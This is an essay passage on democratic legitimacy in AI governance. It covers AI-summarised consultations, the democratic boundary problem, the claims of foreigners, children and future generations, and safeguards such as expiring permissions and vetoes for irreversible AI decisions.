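If everyone were consulted, people would not have to defer to a few assembly members chosen by lot. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI can overcome the limited representativeness of assemblies, which have only tens or hundreds of members, by processing the views of far more people. But a large sample can still be unrepresentative. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received about 2.4 million replies to its election poll and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose badly. The prediction failed because the people who replied were unlike the electorate, and Roosevelt won 61 per cent of the vote. A chatbot's users likewise differ from humanity as a whole in many ways.

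AI models may also distort what people tell them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. They also tended to cover a narrower range of moral views than exists in the world. If such models summarise millions of answers, the summaries may reflect the models' values more than the respondents'.

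Suppose that 100 million people take part and the model's summary leaves out any view held by fewer than 3 per cent. The summary would then omit an objection shared by 2 million people. A random assembly of 150 would include at least one of those 2 million 95 per cent of the time, and that member could insist that the others listen.

Landemore proposes reporting the results by region, so that disagreement between Europe and Africa, for example, remains visible. She would also have several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions dropped along the way. The debate would help less if the models shared biases, which is likely when a few companies train them on similar data. The online deliberation in her second tier is a stronger safeguard, because people could see what the draft had left out and object.

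There is some evidence that AI can help summarise people's views. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine on several thousand people in Britain. The system drafted a group statement from members' opinions and revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms. But these were small groups whose members could read the statement and reply, which is very different from summarising a billion conversations.

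Some developers replace participants with simulations of them. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise this in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A simulation can predict what a person might say, but it cannot authorise anything on her behalf or object that the prediction was wrong.

Organisers could make an AI-run consultation much easier to check by publishing the anonymised answers alongside the summary. Outside groups could then search the answers for objections that the summary left out. The answers would still not include objections from people who had no internet connection, were too young to open an account, or had never heard of the consultation.

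## People who cannot take part in the decision

Even a consultation that reached every adult on Earth would leave out children and people not yet born. National decisions on AI usually also leave out foreigners, who could take part if governments consulted them. Whether these groups should have a say depends on who counts as the population, and governments cannot settle that by holding a vote.

### Why no vote can settle who may vote

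A government that held a referendum on who belongs to the electorate would first have to decide who could vote in it, which would take another referendum, and so on without end. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of a peace treaty for Northern Ireland. A unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be committed democrats and still disagree about who should vote on it. The unionist might want the whole United Kingdom to vote, or Northern Ireland alone. The nationalist would reject both electorates because she thinks the border itself is illegitimate.

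The political scientist Robert Dahl concluded that democratic ideas give no definite answer about who belongs in the electorate. Arrhenius finds this too pessimistic. He argues that democracy is an ideal as well as a method of voting, and that people can use the ideal to judge which electorate is right.

### Affected by a decision or subject to it

The all-affected principle is one such standard, but it seems circular, because who is entitled to vote depends on the result of the vote. If a country adopts an AI system, foreigners may feel the effects and so deserve a vote, but they would deserve none if the country rejected the system, since it would not affect them.

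In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin avoids the circularity in deciding who gets to decide by including everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. In practice, everyone in the world would vote on everything. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin accepts this as the ideal, though he admits that it may be politically impossible. He also thinks that including unaffected people does no harm, because they would vote at random and make no difference.

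That is wrong for small electorates. Harwood's voters rejected their measure on large projects by 220 votes. If the world's roughly six billion adults had also voted, each by tossing a coin, one side would typically have led by tens of thousands of those votes, and the town's margin would almost never have decided the result.

The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom the decision's rules bind. The philosopher David Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, defends it as the better guide to who should vote. Governments use force to back laws that shape people's whole lives, and a vote gives people some protection against domination. Having an interest at stake does not by itself justify a vote. A job candidate has a great deal at stake in a selection committee's choice and can demand fair consideration, but nobody thinks she should sit on the committee.

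Goodin answers that states now make many laws that apply to foreigners, such as laws on terrorism and drug trafficking, so almost everyone is subject to several governments. Miller replies that a law most foreigners have never heard of does not shape their lives in the relevant way. His reply holds for a translator abroad who loses clients to an American AI model, since no American law requires anything of her. It is weaker for an AI system that decides visa applications, because the state will enforce the system's decisions against people who never had a vote there.

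Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected one, since being bound by a law is one way of being affected. The dispute is then about which effects are serious enough to justify a say, and what kind of say. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, point out that people can have influence without a vote, for instance by speaking at a hearing or through a law that requires decision-makers to review the effects on them. That comes close to Miller's fair consideration.

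### A decision that reaches 500 million foreigners

Suppose that a country of 50 million people approves an AI system by 60 per cent, and that the system will also change the working lives of 500 million people abroad. For simplicity, let everyone vote, whatever their age. The result depends on the electorate:

| Who votes | Support needed abroad |
|---|---|
| The country's own people | None |
| Everyone affected, with one vote each | More than 49% |
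| Everyone affected, with ten votes for each citizen and one for each foreigner | More than 40% |

Under the all-subjected principle, the country's 50 million people decide alone if the country enforces no rules on the 500 million foreigners. The proposal wins by 30 million votes to 20 million. It would win even if every foreigner objected, so 520 million of the 550 million people could oppose the system and still have to live with it.

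With one vote for everyone affected, the proposal needs more than 275 million votes. Citizens supply 30 million of these, so more than 245 million must come from abroad. But even if all 50 million citizens wanted the system for their own hospitals and schools, 56 per cent of the foreigners could block it. Fung and Gray summarise Anna Stilz's objection that outsiders with different values and priorities can undermine a group's power to govern itself.

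The table's last row gives more votes to people with more at stake, an idea that Angell and Huseby examine in *The All Affected Principle*. The row assumes that each citizen has ten times as much at stake as each foreigner. Somebody would have to measure this ratio, and if they put it at twenty, the support needed abroad would fall from 40 to 30 per cent.

Under Miller's approach, the country could change the decision instead of the electorate. If it could confine the system's effects to its own territory, its people could reasonably decide alone. This is feasible for software that sorts hospital waiting lists, but not for a frontier model that anyone in the world can download.

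### Foreigners and the talks between Trump and Xi

The presidents of the United States and China discussed AI twice in autumn 2026. Their countries together have about 1.75 billion people, so nearly four fifths of humanity lives under neither government.

On 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the US one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

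Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

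Nobody in Kenya or Brazil authorized either president. That matters little for a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons, which requires nothing of Kenyans or Brazilians and makes them safer. They would have a much stronger complaint if the two presidents agreed on how quickly to develop superintelligence, or if they failed to agree and raced. An agreement on speed would bind only the two governments, so the all-subjected principle would give Kenyans and Brazilians no say in it. The all-affected principle would give them nearly as strong a claim as Americans have.

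The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022) that people too often judge global AI governance by its outcomes alone. They think legitimacy also requires the decision-making process to meet at least a democratic minimum, and that much existing global AI governance does not meet it. A critic could reply that China is not a democracy, so insisting on this minimum might prevent the only agreement that would protect everyone.

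One answer is to start by giving these people something less than a vote. Goodin (2010) observes in *Global democracy* that national democracies limited arbitrary rule and made rulers accountable early in their history, and gave everyone the vote very late. An environmental treaty already gives outsiders some rights short of a vote. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires a state that plans, for example, a nuclear power station to notify neighbours who might suffer serious harm, consult them, and take their comments into account. The neighbours get information and an answer, but no veto. Austria has used the convention to object to reactors across its borders. A similar treaty on frontier AI would be much easier to set up than Landemore and Tang's global assembly, although the United States signed the Espoo Convention but never ratified it, and China did not join.

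### Children

Both principles include children, who live under their country's laws and feel the effects of its decisions. States exclude them from voting because they are not yet good judges of political questions, and the exclusion seems fair because it is temporary. This defence is weaker for transformative AI, because a child who is eight in 2026 will first vote in 2036, when AI may already be as powerful as the signatories of the July statement warned.

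Until then, other people have to decide for her. Parents already make most decisions for their children, because they know them well and usually want them to flourish. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs has discussed giving parents extra votes to cast for their children. Goodin suspects that grandparents would use the votes more impartially. Extra votes would change little if parents cast them as they cast their own, and a parent whose job depends on slowing AI down or speeding it up may find it hard to vote differently for a child.

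Courts can overrule parents when a child's welfare requires it, for instance by ordering a blood transfusion that the parents refuse on religious grounds. This works because judges can hear medical evidence about one child. No judge could establish in the same way which AI policy is best for every child in the country.

The rules for medical research are a better model. Adults may volunteer for quite dangerous experiments, but American rules generally bar parents from enrolling a healthy child in research with more than minimal risk. They allow more risk if the child is ill and may benefit directly. Researchers must also usually ask for the child's own agreement if the child is old enough to give it. Applied to AI, these rules would allow adults to take less risk with their children's future than with their own, unless the children stood to gain a great deal.

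Older children can also speak for themselves, and a 15-year-old may know more than her parents about growing up with a chatbot. Austria has let people vote at 16 since 2007, and Belgium's assembly on AI invited 16-year-olds too.

### People not yet born

People who have not yet been born cannot instruct a delegate, choose a gyroscopic representative (one who follows her own convictions) or vote anyone out. The trustee model comes closest to representing them, because a trustee needs no instructions. But a trustee also owes an explanation to the people whose interests she serves, and people born in 2100 cannot question it or object to it. Voters alive now have to authorize her, and their interests may conflict with those of later generations.

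Family feeling does not extend very far into the future either. Goodin supposes that everyone has two children and that a new generation is born every 30 years. A person alive today would then have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years from now. (Goodin's text gives 256, which is the figure for the eighth generation.) Each of those descendants would have 1,023 other ancestors in that person's generation. Nobody can feel about such distant relatives as they do about their own children.

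Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that leaving out distant generations does not violate the all-affected principle, because people alive today cannot affect them. A well-known argument for this surprising claim, made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that a large change in policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations entirely different people exist. Those people cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Even if this argument succeeds, it shows only that distant generations have no claim to a vote, and a decision that left everyone in 2300 miserable would still be terrible.

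Goodin thinks democracies should protect future people through legal duties and an official who enforces them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how they consider the long term, and recommend changes, but cannot block a decision. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to meet the aim. It must also publish its response.

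Sophie Howe, the first Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. Ministers cited its cost as well as its environmental impact, so she may not have changed the outcome. Her successor could ask why a Welsh health board is adopting an AI system, but has no power over the companies that build frontier models.

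Offices with stronger powers have not lasted. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner who could delay bills by asking for time to study them, but it appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006. Hungary's commissioner took office in 2008, but in 2012 the post became a less independent deputy position under the general ombudsman. Goodin regards protecting future people as a democratic duty that majorities have no right to abandon, but he admits that they can always vote to abandon it.

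### Speaking for people who are absent

Mansbridge's surrogate representatives speak for people who cannot vote for them. Her example in *Rethinking Representation* is Barney Frank, a gay congressman from Massachusetts who felt responsible for gay people across the United States. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such representatives sometimes feel responsible to people outside their districts but are not formally accountable to them. Many gay Americans could at least give Frank money or criticise him in public. Because Mansbridge applies her standards to the whole legislature, a group can be well served even if its members' own representatives ignore it.

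Burke called a related idea virtual representation. In a letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe in 1792, he defined it as a "communion of interests" and a sympathy in feelings and desires between people and those who act in their name without being chosen by them. Birmingham, for example, had no member of Parliament, but members for other trading towns had similar reasons to protect commerce. British politicians had used a cruder version in the 1760s to tell American colonists that Parliament already represented them. But Burke thought virtual representation could not last without some basis in actual representation, and he wrote the letter to argue that Irish Catholics should be able to vote.

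Whether decision-makers share the interests of people who cannot take part in decisions about AI depends on the issue. A senator from Michigan would die in the same catastrophe as a farmer in Kenya, so she can represent him quite well on preventing one. She would represent him much less well on jobs and taxes, because money that an American AI company earns in Nairobi may pay for schools in Detroit.

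Surrogates may also invent the interests they claim to serve. An AI executive might say that future generations would want faster progress, and a campaigner might say that they would want a ban, but no one in those generations can contradict either claim. Claims about what foreigners want are easy to check by asking them. Children can answer some questions now and judge the rest later. For people not yet born, surrogates can limit themselves to interests that almost anyone would have, such as health, safety and still having choices to make. They should also disclose what they would gain from being believed, and legislators should hear from rival surrogates.

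These checks still leave plenty of room for disagreement. Nearly anyone would want both a cure for cancer and protection from catastrophe, but this does not show how much of one they would give up for the other.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

A leader who expects to lose office over a mistake will take more care, but losing office is about the worst that voters can do to her. She would lose the same job over a bad tax as over a permanent loss of control over AI, so the penalty does not grow with the harm. People who cannot vote or are not yet alive cannot impose even this penalty.

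Goodin also objects to irreversible decisions themselves. If people have a right to make their own laws, so will the people who come after them, and no electorate may take that freedom away. On this view, a majority that commits its successors to AI they cannot switch off exceeds its authority. Applied strictly, the argument would rule out too much, because refusing a technology can also close off options. It is more plausible as a reason to keep choices open when the burden of doing so is reasonable.

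The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) why keeping a choice open has value. Suppose that an AI system has an 80 per cent chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 20 per cent chance of doing permanent damage worth 300. A year of testing would reveal which, but would reduce the benefits to 90. On average, the two options are worth:

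Adopt now: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

Test first: 0.8 × 90 = 72

If the country could instead withdraw a bad system after losing only 20, adopting now would be worth 76, slightly more than testing first. There is also no reason to wait if the test reveals nothing, because the country would then face the same gamble a year later with less to gain.

Goodin favours supermajorities for big decisions such as constitutional amendments. A two-thirds rule would have stopped the country of 50 million from adopting its system on a 60 per cent vote. But if support had risen to 67 per cent, the 500 million foreigners would still have had no say. A supermajority rule also favours whatever outcome follows a failed vote. It protects the people at risk where companies need permission to release a model, but it would protect the companies where they may release one unless legislators stop them, as in most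 of the United States.

Expiring permissions avoid this problem because they end unless legislators renew them. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament still gives that consent for no more than five years at a time. A legislature could license a frontier model for a year, first for outside testers, then for a few hospitals and firms, and only later for the public. This works while the model stays on the company's computers. Once the company lets people download the model, nobody can enforce the expiry, so allowing downloads should be the last step.

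A veto gives the most protection to people at risk, but it also stops good decisions. If 20 affected countries each had a veto and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving a beneficial system, all 20 would approve it only about 12 per cent of the time. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful action goes ahead because any one actor can take it alone.

Vetoes are easier to justify when they are narrow. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, for example, says that states may not relocate these peoples without their consent. A town could have a similar veto over a system that would take control of its water supply. But a danger such as human extinction threatens everyone, so giving a veto to those at risk would mean giving one to every person on Earth.

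### People who cannot wait

All these safeguards take time, and some people have little time left to live. If Amodei is right that AI could soon cure most major diseases, many patients will die during any long delay of diseases it could have cured. Most of them will not have voted for the delay, and those in other countries will have had no vote on it. Under the all-affected principle, they have as strong a claim to a say in the decision as people who fear the technology.

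How long a delay is justified depends partly on who counts as the population. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that if all possible future lives count, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify waiting more than 10 million years. If only people alive today count, speed matters far more, because they will benefit only if the technology arrives within their lifetimes. Many philosophers reject Bostrom's calculation because they think a person who never exists loses nothing. But even modest concern for later generations favours more caution than a cancer patient might choose for herself.

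Patients have won earlier access to drugs before. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand experimental drugs sooner. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval, which lets some drugs for serious diseases reach patients on early evidence while companies complete further trials. A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, and they may prefer that risk to dying untreated. An AI model that could design cures might also help someone design a virus, which would harm people who had not accepted that risk.

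Legislators can reduce this conflict by letting medical researchers use a model under supervision while other uses wait. That does not help if the cure depends on a more capable model that is dangerous to train. Legislators who delay its training owe patients the same kind of justification Pitkin required of representatives who override their constituents' wishes. They should publish an estimate of how many people will die waiting and explain what they expect the delay to prevent.
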